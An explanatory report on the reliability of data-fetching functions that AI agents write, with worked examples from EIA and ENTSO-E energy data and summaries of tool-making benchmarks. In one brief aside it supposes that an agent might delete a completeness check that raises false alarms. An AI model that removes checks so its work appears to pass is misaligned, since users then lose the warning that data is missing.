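# Reliability of data-fetching tools that AI agents write for themselves

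## How an agent writes a function to fetch official data

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps. At each step it calls a tool or runs some code, reads the result and chooses what to do next. An ordinary program called the harness runs the tool calls and passes the results back to the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "scaffold" for much the same thing. People use agents to look up official figures, such as electricity demand or fuel prices. Energy agencies and grid operators, which run electricity transmission systems, publish these figures in a form that programs can download, and an agent can write its own function to download them. Such a function is a generated tool, which the agent may use once or save for later tasks.

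The tools that agents write can run without an error and still return the wrong data. Few studies measure how often this happens with official data, so most of the evidence comes from research on other kinds of tools or data.

### One request, from question to number

Suppose someone asks for the average hourly electricity demand on the Texas grid last year. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) offers hourly grid data through an API, an interface that lets programs request data. An agent starting from scratch reads EIA's *API Technical Documentation* and finds that the datasets are arranged as a tree. A request for "electricity" returns six branches, including retail sales, power plant operations and grid data. The grid branch contains datasets on regions, sub-regions, fuel types and the exchange of power between areas.

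The agent first has to choose a source, and the wrong one can still produce a believable figure. For example, to estimate average demand on the main Texas grid, the agent could divide the state's annual retail electricity sales by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The result would measure something else, because retail sales leave out energy lost in the wires and the state includes places such as El Paso that belong to another grid.

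Then comes the filter, which EIA calls a facet. If a request omits a facet, the API returns every matching row. The retail dataset has six sector codes, one of which is the total of the others, so a function that adds up an unfiltered reply counts every kilowatt-hour twice. A filter value that does not exist causes no error either, just an empty reply. This is easier to run into than it sounds: a sample reply in EIA's manual has the commercial sector as CO, while the list of valid codes has COM. (Other mistakes do get caught. A request for data at a "millennial" frequency brings back an error and a list of the valid frequencies.)

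The manual is also inconsistent about units. One of its examples gives the electricity price in cents per kilowatt-hour, and another gives the same column in dollars. The sales column is named "Megawatthours Sold", but its listed unit is "million kilowatthours", which is a thousand times larger. A function that uses a unit copied from the manual may therefore get it wrong. The data rows in the manual's examples include their own unit labels, so a function can avoid the problem by reading the label from the reply.

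Next, the agent has to parse the reply. Since January 2024, EIA has sent its values as text instead of numbers. Python ranks the text "9800" above "10200" because it compares text character by character, and 9 is greater than 1. If the agent looks for the hour of peak demand without first converting the values to numbers, it could get the wrong hour without seeing an error.

A first draft of the whole function might look like this, with REGION_DATA standing for the dataset's address and D for demand:

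```python
def average_demand(region, start, end):
    reply = requests.get(REGION_DATA, params={
        "api_key": KEY,
        "frequency": "hourly",
        "data[]": "value",
        "facets[respondent][]": region,
        "facets[type][]": "D",
        "start": start,
        "end": end,
    }).json()
    rows = reply["response"]["data"]
    values = [float(r["value"]) for r in rows if r["value"]]
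    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

It is tidy code, and a programmer skimming it might well approve it. Several decisions are buried in it all the same.

The word "hourly" sets the time zone. A comment in Grid Status' *Source code for gridstatus.eia*, a human-written client for the same data, explains that "hourly" means universal time and "local-hourly" means local time. A year in universal time starts at 6 p.m. on New Year's Eve in Texas. This hardly affects an annual average, since it swaps only six of 8,760 hours, but it gives the wrong answer to a question about demand at 5 p.m.

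The second-to-last line handles missing values. It skips blank hours, which is defensible if the blanks fall at random but less so if they cluster during a storm. But it keeps any hour that arrives as the text "0". If a grid operator's system reported 200 missing hours as zeros, the average would come out 2.3% too low. EIA's retail examples contain a similar zero, with both price and revenue listed as 0 for Arizona's transportation sector in 2010. Presumably the sector bought no electricity and so had no price, but a function averaging prices would still include the 0.

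The draft also sends only one request. EIA returns at most 5,000 rows per request, so the draft's average for a full year covers only some of the hours. The draft returns this average without the unit, the number of hours included or the dates they cover. The agent then puts the number in a sentence, and the user sees only that sentence.

### Four ways to arrange the work

An agent may call a tool that people wrote, such as the Grid Status client, instead of writing its own code for such a request. The agent still picks the dataset, the dates and the filters, and it can leave the time zone at the default without reading the comment that explains it. But somebody who knows the data has already dealt with part of the problem, and other users may have found the bugs.

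With one-off code, the agent writes a script to answer one question and then discards it. A mistake in the script affects only that task, but the script for the next task may contain a new one.

With a tool library, the agent saves the function under a name and description and calls it in later tasks. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) gives the basic reason for making tools, which is that some tasks have no suitable tool written by people. Such gaps are common in official statistics because every agency has its own routes, codes and formats. Agents save the functions because reading the manual and debugging the request takes many model calls, while calling a finished function takes one.

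Reusing stored tools saves work but can make results less reliable. Ren and colleagues warn that unreliable tools, once stored, can corrupt an agent's later behaviour through repeated retrieval. Reuse can also make data errors harder to notice. If an agent writes separate code for each of ten tasks, the errors will probably differ, and someone comparing the answers may notice that they disagree. That comparison won't reveal an error that all ten tasks share because they called the same defective tool. However, a library also gives people a single place to look for errors, and one repair fixes every later use. Whether reuse improves reliability overall depends on whether anyone checks the tool, and on what the check consists of.

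In the remaining arrangement, the agent builds a retrieval from data operators, which are named processing steps, such as load, filter or join, with declared inputs and outputs. *DataFlow* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with nearly 200 operators and an agent that assembles them into pipelines from a plain-language request. The system prepares training data for language models, but the design also applies to retrieving official statistics. Declared inputs let the harness reject a step that receives the wrong kind of table, but not a filter step that receives a valid code for the wrong region. This arrangement overlaps with generated tools, because DataFlow's agent can write and debug a new operator when the existing ones don't suffice.

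### From tool makers in 2023 to current agents

Three papers from May 2023 established the basic method. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function from three worked examples of a task, then test it on three more. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, called the finished function to handle the rest of the task's instances. Together, the two models performed about as well as GPT-4 doing both jobs, at a much lower cost. When a test failed, GPT-4 rewrote the function call in the test rather than the function itself, so testing was partly a search for the right way to call the function. If this method were used to fetch data, the cheaper model would get the function and some sample calls but would not have read the agency's manual, so it would have trouble noticing a wrong unit.

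*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) separated making a tool from deciding how to use it, and added a repair stage that starts when the code produces an error message. If the code runs without an error, its output becomes the answer, so a function that runs but returns the wrong figure is never repaired.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and keeps a growing library of code skills. The agent saves a skill once another copy of GPT-4 confirms that the task succeeded. In a new world, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting, while a version without the library succeeded in two of three and needed an average of 36 rounds. The agent finds a saved skill by comparing the new task with the skill's written description. In a library of data tools, a function described as returning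 average demand would therefore be retrieved for every question about average demand, even if it computed something else.

*DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent write its actions as Python functions instead of choosing from a fixed list, and adds the functions that execute successfully to a library. This test is easier to pass than Voyager's critic or the three extra examples used by Cai and colleagues, and the draft function for Texas would pass it.

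Since then the practice has spread into ordinary agent software. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) describes ToolMaker, an agent that turns the code published with scientific papers into callable tools and installs whatever the code depends on. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic recommended that agents write code to use external services instead of calling each service's tools directly. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* adds that an agent can save working code as a reusable function. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside systems.) The main attraction is again lower cost, since code can filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet so that the model reads only five rows. But this filtering also makes the data harder to check, because a model that reads five rows won't notice that row 6,000 is blank. By 2026, saved items included whole folders of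 instructions and scripts, and there were registries for sharing them, according to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026).

Current agents usually write tools even when nothing requires them to. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a bare command line and a file system for 105 desktop tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script in 89 of them. It created 776 scripts in all and ran 192, about a quarter, more than once, so most were one-off code. The reuse that Lu and colleagues counted also took place within a single task. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same of Live-SWE-agent, a programming agent that builds its own editing and search utilities. Other agents are designed to keep tools for longer. The agent in *EvoSpatial* (2026), which answers questions about spatial scenes, writes a helper only when the existing tools can't do the computation,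 and considers it for later reuse if it passes a set of admission checks.

### Silent failure, and three questions about a tool

A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that comes with no error or warning that reaches the user. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, define it in nearly the same way for agents that analyse data. They point out that it is hard to catch because a task can finish normally and give a plausible result based on a flawed assumption. In a loud failure, the user sees an error, a refusal or a statement that the agent could not obtain the data.

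EIA attaches a warning to a reply that hits the row limit. The draft function reads only the data rows and discards the rest of the reply, including the warning, so it never reaches the user and the failure is silent.

Small choices in the code can determine whether a failure is loud or silent. If the draft is given a region code that doesn't exist, it receives an empty list, divides by zero and crashes, so the failure is loud only by luck. Programmers often add a line to prevent such crashes, for example by returning 0 when the list is empty. The same mistake then produces a demand of zero. Most readers would at least find zero odd, but they wouldn't notice if an average covered only part of the year.

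Studies of generated tools measure whether the code ran, whether the answer was right, or whether the tool is right on other inputs, and they often report one of these as if it covered the rest. But code can run and still give a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues tested models on word problems about tables. When the model could call an outside calculation service, it produced a valid final answer every time, but the answer was correct 77.6% of the time. With CREATOR's best variant, answers were valid 100% of the time and correct 94.7% of the time. Those models are old now, but newer ones also produce wrong output that looks right. When Lu and colleagues sorted the reasons for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on desktop tasks, the most common, at 19.0%, was output that looked correct but lacked the necessary precision. An agent can also get the right answer after its first script crashes, by reading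 the error and writing another script.

A tool that answers one question correctly may still fail on other inputs. Suppose the agent wrote the draft to answer a question about January. January has 744 hours, which fit in one reply, so with complete data the answer is correct. It counts as a success under task completion, the share of tasks whose final answer is accepted. The agent saves the function, a colleague asks about the full year, and the same code averages only 5,000 of the 8,760 hours. Only a held-out test, on inputs the agent never saw while writing the tool, would have exposed the defect beforehand. Cai and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, scoring each tool on 240 further instances of its task, but *What Are Tools Anyway?* objects that all the instances of a task needed the same single tool, which limits how hard the test was.

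To run such a test after the fact, researchers need the trace, the stored record of an agent's steps, code, tool calls and results. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) includes a sample record from its benchmark, in which the agent created a tool to decode a file format, used it at once and passed the task. The record also gives the tool's length (47 lines) and the number of model calls (three), but it doesn't show whether the decoder works on other files. To find out, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had to change their harness to save every generated tool's source code, and then run each tool on five or six hidden inputs, where nearly all of them failed.

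## How a data service can return a wrong answer that looks right

A generated tool can contain bugs, but many of its errors start with the data service. Web services mark each reply with a status code, where 200 means success and codes from 400 up mean an error. A service can send a 200 with well-formed data that covers only part of what the user asked for, or that answers a different question. The draft function for Texas demand doesn't check the status code, but checking it wouldn't have helped, because a reply that leaves out half the year still counts as a success.

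### Five thousand rows out of 8,760

The limit of 5,000 rows per request, or 300 in the XML format, appears in EIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* under the heading "The Data is Wrong", so presumably it has caught out a good many people. One region's hourly demand for a year comes to 8,760 values. A request for all of them brings back 5,000, or 57%, in a reply shaped roughly like this:

```
response:
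    warnings:   the API can only return 5000 rows ...
    total:      "8760"
    frequency:  "hourly"
    data:       (5,000 rows)
request:        (a copy of the request)
```

The "total" field gives the number of rows that match the request, even if the reply contains only some of them. EIA added the warning in November 2022, with advice to narrow the request or fetch the rest in further pages. Both are signs that rows are missing, and both appear beside the data, but the draft function ignores them because it reads only `reply["response"]["data"]`.

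A programmer who knows about "total" can still misuse it. In EIA's examples, "total" arrives as text, and in Python the text "5000" does not equal the number 5000. A function that tests whether the two are equal would flag every reply as incomplete, even the complete ones, and an agent might delete the test to stop the false alarms.

The average can be too high or too low, depending on which rows arrive. Suppose demand is 60 gigawatts from June to September and 45 gigawatts in the other months (made-up figures for a region with hot summers). If the oldest rows come first, the reply stops on the morning of 28 July. If the newest come first, it reaches back only to the afternoon of 6 June.

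| Rows received | Annual total (GWh) | Average (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,760 | 438,120 | 50.0 |
| Oldest 5,000 | 245,640 | 49.1 |
| Newest 5,000 | 266,880 | 53.4 |

Someone who knows the region would notice a total that is about 40% too low, but nobody would question averages that are off by 2% and 7%. The oldest-first reply also contains no data from August, so a function that searches it for the annual peak could easily pick the wrong hour.

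EIA's manual doesn't show which of the two happens. According to EIA, each series has a default order, but the manual doesn't give the one for hourly grid data. The notebook *EIA API* downloads six years of national demand, and the row numbers in its output run backwards in time, a hint that the newest hours came first. But its downloading code is in a separate file and may have requested that order.

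The usual remedy is to fetch the data in pages, advancing the starting row by 5,000 each time. According to a comment in the Grid Status client, however, the API doesn't return rows in a stable order across requests, so paging breaks unless the request also specifies a sort. Without one, the second page can repeat some hours from the first and miss others, and the row count can still be exactly 8,760. The client therefore sorts the rows, calculates the number of pages from "total" and fetches them all. The notebook instead lists all 52,609 hours that should exist and checks for any without a value.

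A saved tool can also start to lose data without any change to its code. In September 2022, EIA fixed a bug that had let some requests receive more than 5,000 rows, according to its change log. Any function that depended on the bug would have started losing rows that month, two months before the warning existed.

Published code for agents can have the same weakness as the draft. Glama's *eia collector*, part of a connector between agents and EIA's data, requests up to 5,000 rows of hourly demand, newest first, and keeps only the data rows from the response. Each request covers 24 hours, so reaching the limit would take more than 200 areas. If someone widened the window to a month, seven areas would exceed the limit, and the oldest data would be missing.

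People, too, mistake truncated results for gaps in the data. In *missing eia data*, a thread on the forum for Eikon, a commercial financial data service, a user asked why a request for EIA series from 2015 onwards had returned values only from April 2021. The best answer, in another copy of the thread titled *missing EIA data*, was that the request had hit a limit of 3,000 data points.

Some services put the "more pages" marker in different places depending on the format of the reply. In Grid Status' own data service, according to its *Pagination* page, a JSON reply has the marker in the body, while a CSV reply has it in the headers, the block of technical information that comes before the content. A function that switches from JSON to CSV will miss the marker unless someone also rewrites the check.

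Open Electricity, a service for Australian energy data, rejects oversized requests. Its *Data Limits* sets a maximum of 32 days for hourly data, and a longer request gets a 400 error with a message that includes the maximum. Fetching a full year of hourly data therefore takes twelve requests, but the agent learns the limit on its first attempt and can fix its code.

### When a missing value means "same as before"

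European grid operators publish their data on the Transparency Platform run by their association, ENTSO-E. A file from the platform usually contains a curve type field, and a function that doesn't read this field can misinterpret every gap in the series.

ENTSO-E (2024) defines five curve types. Under type A01, the file has a value for every interval. Under type A03, "variable sized blocks", the publisher can leave out any point whose value is the same as the previous one. Each point has a position number, and its time is the start of the period plus (position − 1) × the interval length. Its value holds until the next point, or until the end of the period if there is no next point. In a help page, ENTSO-E describes A03 as widely used on the new version of the platform, because it makes the files smaller.

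Take a constructed day on which electricity costs €20 per megawatt-hour in hours 1 to 18, then 80, 90 and 80 in the next three hours, and 40 in hours 22 to 24. An A03 file needs only five points for it:

| Position | 1 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (€) | 20 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 40 |

The true daily average is (18 × 20 + 80 + 90 + 80 + 3 × 40) / 24 = 730 / 24, or €30.4. A function that averages the points it received gets 310 / 5, or €62, about twice the right answer. Other common ways of handling missing data go wrong by different amounts:

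| What the function does about the 19 missing hours | Daily average (€) |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last value, as A03 requires | 30.4 |
| Leaves them out | 62.0 |
| Draws straight lines between the points, then holds the last value | 51.7 |
| Counts them as zero | 12.9 |

Each of these takes about one line of Python and runs without an error, and all four averages are believable electricity prices. The plain average is so far off because A03 compresses the long flat stretches, which here are the cheap hours, but keeps every point of the evening peak.

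Testing the function on a single day might not reveal the mistake. If no two neighbouring hours have the same price, the A03 file contains all 24 points, and the plain average is correct. An agent could write its function on such a day, find that the result matches the platform's website, and save the tool.

A function that ignores the position numbers and assigns the values in order from midnight makes a different error. On the constructed day, it would put the €90 evening peak between 2 and 3 a.m. A user of the home-automation software openHAB reported a similar error in *Entsoe binding has problem with same prices in one day*. When three consecutive hours in Belgium had the same price, every later price that day was assigned to the wrong hour. The user relied on those prices to decide when to stop feeding solar power into the grid.

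Developers of such software have also struggled with the format. The developer of a home-energy app, posting in *Power by the Hour*, thought the skipped prices were a bug at ENTSO-E and contacted its support team. The app discarded the affected data, which is better than shifting it. The release notes of entsoe-py, a Python library for the platform, list a fix for a curve-type bug that appeared when a value repeated at the end of a block, as in hours 22 to 24 above. According to Safety's copy of the notes, a later release stopped the library from deleting genuine values as duplicates, and another fixed a bug caused by the new duplicate rule. Users of these projects noticed problems and complained, but a function that an agent has just written has had no users to do this.

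Filling every gap with the previous value isn't safe either. Under type A02, a skipped position means no reading was taken. Under A05, the value moves in a straight line from one point to the next, so the method that gave €51.7 would be correct.

Even within A03, a gap between periods means that data is missing, whereas a skipped position inside a period repeats the last value. In an example from ENTSO-E (2022), one period ends at 10:00 and the next begins at 12:00, and nobody supplied data for the two hours in between. A function that joins the periods before filling the gaps fills those two hours with made-up values.

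### Hours, units and revisions

On the autumn day when European clocks go back, the local day has 25 hours. ENTSO-E's rule for A01 is to divide the length of the period by the interval, so an hourly file for that day has 25 positions. A function that always builds a 24-hour table drops the last hour, and one that keeps one row per clock time drops one of the two hours that begin at 2 a.m. *The ENTSO-E Transparency Platform* (Hirth, Mühlenpfordt and Bulkeley, 2018) calls the extra hour a "notorious weak spot" of power data but reports no systematic problem with it in the platform's figures for 2015 and 2016, so the fault is more likely to be in the code that reads the data.

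Services also label times differently. Catalyst Cooperative's *core eia930 hourly operations*, which documents a cleaned version of EIA's hourly grid data, defines the timestamp as the end of the hour, while ENTSO-E's positions mark the start. A row labelled 17:00 therefore covers 4 to 5 p.m. in the American data and 5 to 6 p.m. in the European data, and a function that joins the two on the label misaligns every row by an hour. The convention also varies within EIA's data, so the Grid Status client has a separate rule for daily gas prices, which the end-of-period rule would have put on the wrong day.

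According to EIA's manual, a request for monthly data starting on 2008-02-01 leaves out February, because the server labels the month "2008-02" and treats that as earlier than "2008-02-01". A function that requests a calendar year from 1 January to 31 December would get only eleven months, so an annual total would be roughly a twelfth too low. EIA recommends starting the range on the last day of the previous month, which few programmers would think to do unprompted.

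Leaving out a setting can be just as risky. Luminati (2023), in *APIv2 Webinar*, told EIA's users that a request without a frequency gets a default, which varies between data areas. A function that receives monthly rows from one dataset may therefore receive annual rows from another. EIA also still accepts series codes from the first version of its API and translates them, but it cautions that the match is imperfect and that users may receive more or fewer rows than they expected. An agent that copies an example from an old tutorial could have this problem.

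The main unit error is confusing power with energy. ENTSO-E's format can carry either constant power in megawatts or energy in megawatt-hours for each interval. Adding up hourly megawatt values gives the right number of megawatt-hours, because each value covers one hour. With 15-minute data, the same sum is four times too large. At a steady 1,000 megawatts, a day's 96 values add up to 96,000, but the energy is 24,000 megawatt-hours. When Hirth and colleagues examined the platform, Germany, Austria and Belgium reported every 15 minutes, Britain and Ireland every 30, and most other countries every hour. A tool written to sum France's hourly values would have overstated Germany's consumption fourfold.

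A function can also fetch a real official figure that isn't the one the user needed. The platform publishes electricity load about an hour after the event, while the other statistics that Hirth and colleagues compared it with are revised. In almost every country the sources differed persistently, often by more than 10%. Austria's load was about 20% lower on the platform. ENTSO-E said this was because the platform's figure covered one grid operator's area, while the other figure covered the whole country, including railways and factories with their own power plants. Neither figure was a mistake, but an agent would be wrong to report the smaller one as Austria's total consumption.

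Revisions can make the same function return different numbers on different days. EIA constantly updates the data behind its API, and the current version lacks the first version's field showing when a series last changed. The hourly grid data also comes in more than one form. Catalyst Cooperative lists both the net generation that regional grid bodies originally reported and a version that EIA has adjusted. In a companion page, *EIA Form 930*, Catalyst Cooperative warns that EIA publishes the raw figures as it receives them, with outliers and missing values, which EIA tries to deal with in its daily and national totals. A function that adds up the regional hours may therefore not reproduce EIA's own daily figure, even if the code is correct.

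Missing values cause the most trouble when a function turns them into zeros. ENTSO-E's rule is not to read a gap as zero unless the parties have specifically agreed to it. Hirth and colleagues found that 2.5% of load values were missing for Italy in 2015 and 2016, 7.5% for Sweden and 86% for Cyprus. Counting the gaps as zeros would lower each country's average by roughly the percentage of values missing. Somebody would catch the absurd result for Cyprus, but Italy's would go unnoticed.

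Data can also go missing from one category because it has moved to another. Latvia's one large hydropower entry on the platform changed from "reservoir" to "run-of-river" in March 2015. A function that requests only "reservoir" data would make the plant appear to have shut down. In EIA's fuel data, Grid Status found both "Pumped Storage" and "Pumped storage", and an exact match on either name misses the rows under the other.

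### Probes of 15 public services

The documentation shows how these failures can happen, but not how many services behave this way. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They sent each one a search without a filter, the same search with the correct filter, and then two or three versions with a plausible wrong name for the filter. If a wrong name returned exactly the same count as the unfiltered search and no warning, the service had ignored the filter. They also tried a typo in a filter's value and a request for more records per page than the service allows.

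| Mistake in the request | Services tested | Failed silently |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name for a filter | 15 | 10 |
| Typo in a filter's value | 14 | 3 |
| Page size above the limit | 14 | 6 |
| At least one of these | 15 | 11 |

The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules. The request with the misnamed filter returned a count of 2,921,148, which is 691 times the correct count of 4,225. An expert would probably question that. But iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, and hardly anyone could tell that the number was wrong just by looking at it. When the filter's value contained a typo, iNaturalist's counts were only 1.1 to 1.5 times the correct ones. Agents mostly pass such numbers on to the user, and the same paper tests automatic checks that could prevent this.

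OpenAlex and Crossref, which index research literature, returned an error for all three mistakes, as did openFDA, the US drug regulator's data service. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected the misnamed filter but cut the oversized page short without an error.

Eleven of the 15 services failed on at least one deliberate mistake. The share of ordinary requests that go wrong depends on how often agents make such mistakes, which this count doesn't measure. Dip and colleagues were also lenient in counting a service as correct if it applied a misspelled value literally and found nothing. EIA's empty reply to an unknown sector code would pass by that standard. The services were mostly life-science databases and literature indexes, and none published energy data, so the proportion may not hold for energy agencies and grid operators.

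The difference between services may come partly from where they keep their rules. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent altered requests to services from 27 commercial vendors. Some settings had limits that a program could check, such as a list of allowed values, while others had limits stated only in the text of the documentation. The researchers set aside the requests that the services had interpreted correctly anyway. Of the rest, all 111 that broke a program-checkable limit produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a limit stated only in text failed silently. In one people-search service, a company size of "51,200" filtered the results properly, but "51-200" returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

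This result is limited evidence about the vendors. All the requests went through Monid, an intermediary company with which the researchers are affiliated, and Monid's own checking program raised 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached a vendor. So the experiment mainly shows that a checker catches bad values only when it has a list to compare them with. Such lists are scarce. Li and colleagues found that only 15.2% of 721,320 settings in publicly available API descriptions had any limit that a program could check.

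EIA has lists of valid codes but doesn't always check requests against them, so an unknown sector code gets no error. Before requesting data, a function could fetch the list from the API and check the user's code against it, which takes one extra request.

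## Tests of generated tools on unseen inputs

Held-out tests give some idea of how many generated tools fall into the traps in data services. Two teams ran such tests on a large scale in 2026. In one study almost every tool got every held-out input wrong, and in the other almost every tool got them all right. Neither team used official statistics, so for someone who fetches energy data, the reason the results differ so much is more useful than the results themselves.

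### Nearly every tool wrong, a third of the tasks right

*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) gives agents sessions of eleven tasks, arranged so that a tool written early can be useful later. The agent starts each session with a few ready-made tools, and any tool it adds stays available until the session ends.

| Tasks in a session | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 3 "seed" | Use the ready-made tools |
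| 2 "gap" | Do something no existing tool can do |
| 2 "variant" | Solve a related problem, for which a new tool might serve again |
| 1 "compose" | Combine several tools |
| 1 "regress" | Repeat an earlier kind of task now that the library has grown |
| 2 "adversarial" | Cope with awkward inputs |

Five of the nine sessions involve decoding and converting private file formats, which a model can't have learned from its training data. Three involve numerical work such as curve fitting, also with custom formats, and one uses a mock web service.

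The agents worked under five protocols, or sets of rules for writing tools. Under No-Evolution, the agent has only the ready-made tools. Under EvoSkill-style, it writes itself advice in plain text but no code. Under One-Shot, it can write a function and save it untested. Under CREATOR-style, it must decide whether it needs a tool before writing and rewriting one, and under ToolMaker-style, it must diagnose a tool's errors before rewriting it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, went through the sessions three times under each protocol.

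The three code-producing protocols generated 222 tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran each tool on 10 to 22 held-out inputs, about half ordinary and half deliberately awkward.

| Protocol | Tools saved | Tools with at least one held-out input right |
|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 0 |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 0 |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 7 |

Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) produced no correct results. In the same runs, the agents completed between 31% and 34% of their tasks.

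One of the failed tools was a decoder for a binary file format. An agent wrote it in a CREATOR-style session and reused it once, in a task that the agent passed. The agent passed half of the session's checkable tasks, and nothing in the session pointed to a defect in the decoder, but it failed on all 12 held-out inputs. In a separate run with a larger model, Claude Sonnet, the session scored 0.95 for task completion. Its decoder for the same format passed half of the tests that the agent wrote for it, but also failed on all 12 held-out inputs.

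Both results are possible for the same reason that the draft function for Texas could be right about January and wrong about the full year. Suppose the sample file holds three records, all with short text fields. A decoder that always reads three records and assumes short fields will decode it perfectly. It will also misread nearly every other file in that format. (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy don't show which bytes their decoder misread, so this is only an illustration.)

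Another possible reason the broken functions did little damage to task completion is that the functions weren't contributing much in the first place. The agents failed about two thirds of the tasks, and none of the tool-writing protocols clearly beat the agent that had only the ready-made tools. About two thirds of the calls to saved tools came in tasks that the agent then failed, but the share was similar for the ready-made tools, so the tasks were hard for this model.

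The measured completion rate also depends on how answers are graded. An earlier version of the paper reported 63% to 68% over all 99 tasks. The figure of about a third covers only the 51 tasks per run that a program can check exactly, and it excludes the seed tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy warn that a benchmark can inflate completion rates by giving credit for answers that are merely long or plausible.

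The term "silent rot" is a little too strong for this defect, because crashes are easy to notice and the tools crashed on almost half of the awkward inputs on average. They returned some output on the rest.

### Could the format be wrong and the answer right?

To check whether broken tests explained the score of zero for 215 tools, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote reference solutions by hand, and these passed all 16 sets of hidden tests. They found two test entries that no tool could have passed, but fixing them changed no tool's score. The model also succeeded occasionally. One of its tools, which checks records against a schema, got all 11 hidden inputs right in each of three repeats.

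This shows that the tests can be passed, but whoever wrote the reference solutions could see the tests' inputs and expected outputs. The agent had to choose its own parameters and output layout. A decoder that returned the right values under different field names would presumably also score zero.

This problem occurred in some of the tools that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy published from the runs with Sonnet. One was meant to compute a CRC32 checksum, a standard calculation that Python can do in one line. It produced valid output for every hidden input without crashing, but the answer was always wrong. Its code returns −1 whenever the input isn't raw bytes. If the tests supplied the data as text, every answer would have been −1, which fits those scores. A tool for signing messages with HMAC, which also comes with Python, scored zero too.

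These tools aren't among the 222, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy don't separate wrong values from wrong formats. An unknown part of the 96.8% could therefore come from a mismatch between tool and test. A less important problem with the scoring is that a tool written for a task involving several capabilities was tested on all of them, including jobs it was never meant to do. This lowers a tool's score, but it can't make a partly correct tool fail every test.

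A mismatch can still cause problems in practice, because an agent that retrieves a saved function by its description will make the same kind of guess about its inputs that went into the tests. A function that returns −1 for an input it can't handle has the same flaw as one that returns a demand of zero for an unknown region.

There are other reasons not to apply the 96.8% to data-fetching tools. It comes from one small model. The protocols are adaptations, and the original CREATOR and ToolMaker start from reference tests or an existing code repository, which these agents didn't have. The main results also leave out the mock web service, the part of the benchmark most like an energy agency's API, because its answer checks weren't finished. The Sonnet runs did include it, and one of the published tools fetches a list of users page by page until no pages remain. That tool scored 1.00 for producing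 valid output, 0.89 for code quality (such as documentation and error handling) and zero for correctness. The doubt about formats applies here too, but the code-quality score clearly doesn't help identify the tools that fail.

### Nearly every tool right on every case

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) studies a much better-defined job. An agent follows a written procedure to find the cause of, and remedy for, alarms set off by robots and conveyors on a warehouse's loading dock. The procedure contains 44 questions, such as whether a metric has crossed its threshold, and the agent needs 3 to 10 of them for a typical alarm. In the old system, a second agent wrote new code each time a question came up, which took 10 to 20 model calls. The new system has one saved function per question. Each function takes a warehouse,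 a time and some context, and returns true, false or "no data".

The pipeline that writes these functions first records a live data trace. An agent answers three sample cases of the question by querying the real system, and the trace includes the agent's code, the system's replies, the field names, data types and range of values, and whether each answer was right. A second model then drafts the function from the procedure and the trace.

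The trace supplies details missing from the procedure. For one question, the right answer is "true" when there are no violations, but models kept adding a condition that the count must be above zero. They stopped when the trace included that mistake, marked as wrong. Models also tended to round a value before comparing it with the threshold, so 79.6 would pass a threshold of 80. Copying the working code in the trace, which didn't round, avoided this error.

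Next, the pipeline tests the draft function on 100 to 200 labelled cases, meaning past situations with a known correct answer. If any fail, a model writes a short diagnosis and the function is rewritten, for up to three rounds. The pipeline keeps the version that passes the most cases.

For the final test, Kujanpää and colleagues held back another 8,022 cases, around 180 per function. A function passes only if it handles all of its cases correctly.

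| Functions with every held-out case right (%) | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3 235B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure only | 75.7 | 74.2 | 56.4 |
| With live data trace | 84.9 | 71.6 | 60.4 |
| With repair on labelled cases | 89.3 | 79.9 | 58.7 |
| With both | 94.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |

GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, wrote the functions that Amazon deployed. Real data can make a weaker model's functions worse. Qwen3 235B inferred the wrong columns and column types from the trace, and its functions crashed or returned "no data" where the version written from the procedure alone had worked.

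The 94.5% is an average over 30 complete runs of the pipeline. For 38 of the 44 questions, GLM-4.7 produced a perfect function in every run. Most of the failures came from the functions for three questions, and when these failed, they missed only one to three of roughly 200 cases. The deployed set has 42 perfect functions and two with small known defects.

Kujanpää and colleagues then replayed 1,500 past alarms from start to finish, once with an agent that wrote fresh code and once with an agent that called the saved functions. The saved functions reduced errors from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B (from about 42 alarms to 27) and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air (from about 26 to 11). The fresh code tended to go wrong by using a similar but different metric, or by averaging over a group when the procedure called for checking each member. Sometimes the agent that wrote it reached the right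 conclusion but reported it incorrectly. The saved functions removed both kinds of error and cut the median response time in production by 42%.

Reusing a generated function can improve reliability as well as lower cost, at least when the function has passed about 180 unseen cases before anyone depends on it.

### What the warehouse functions still got wrong

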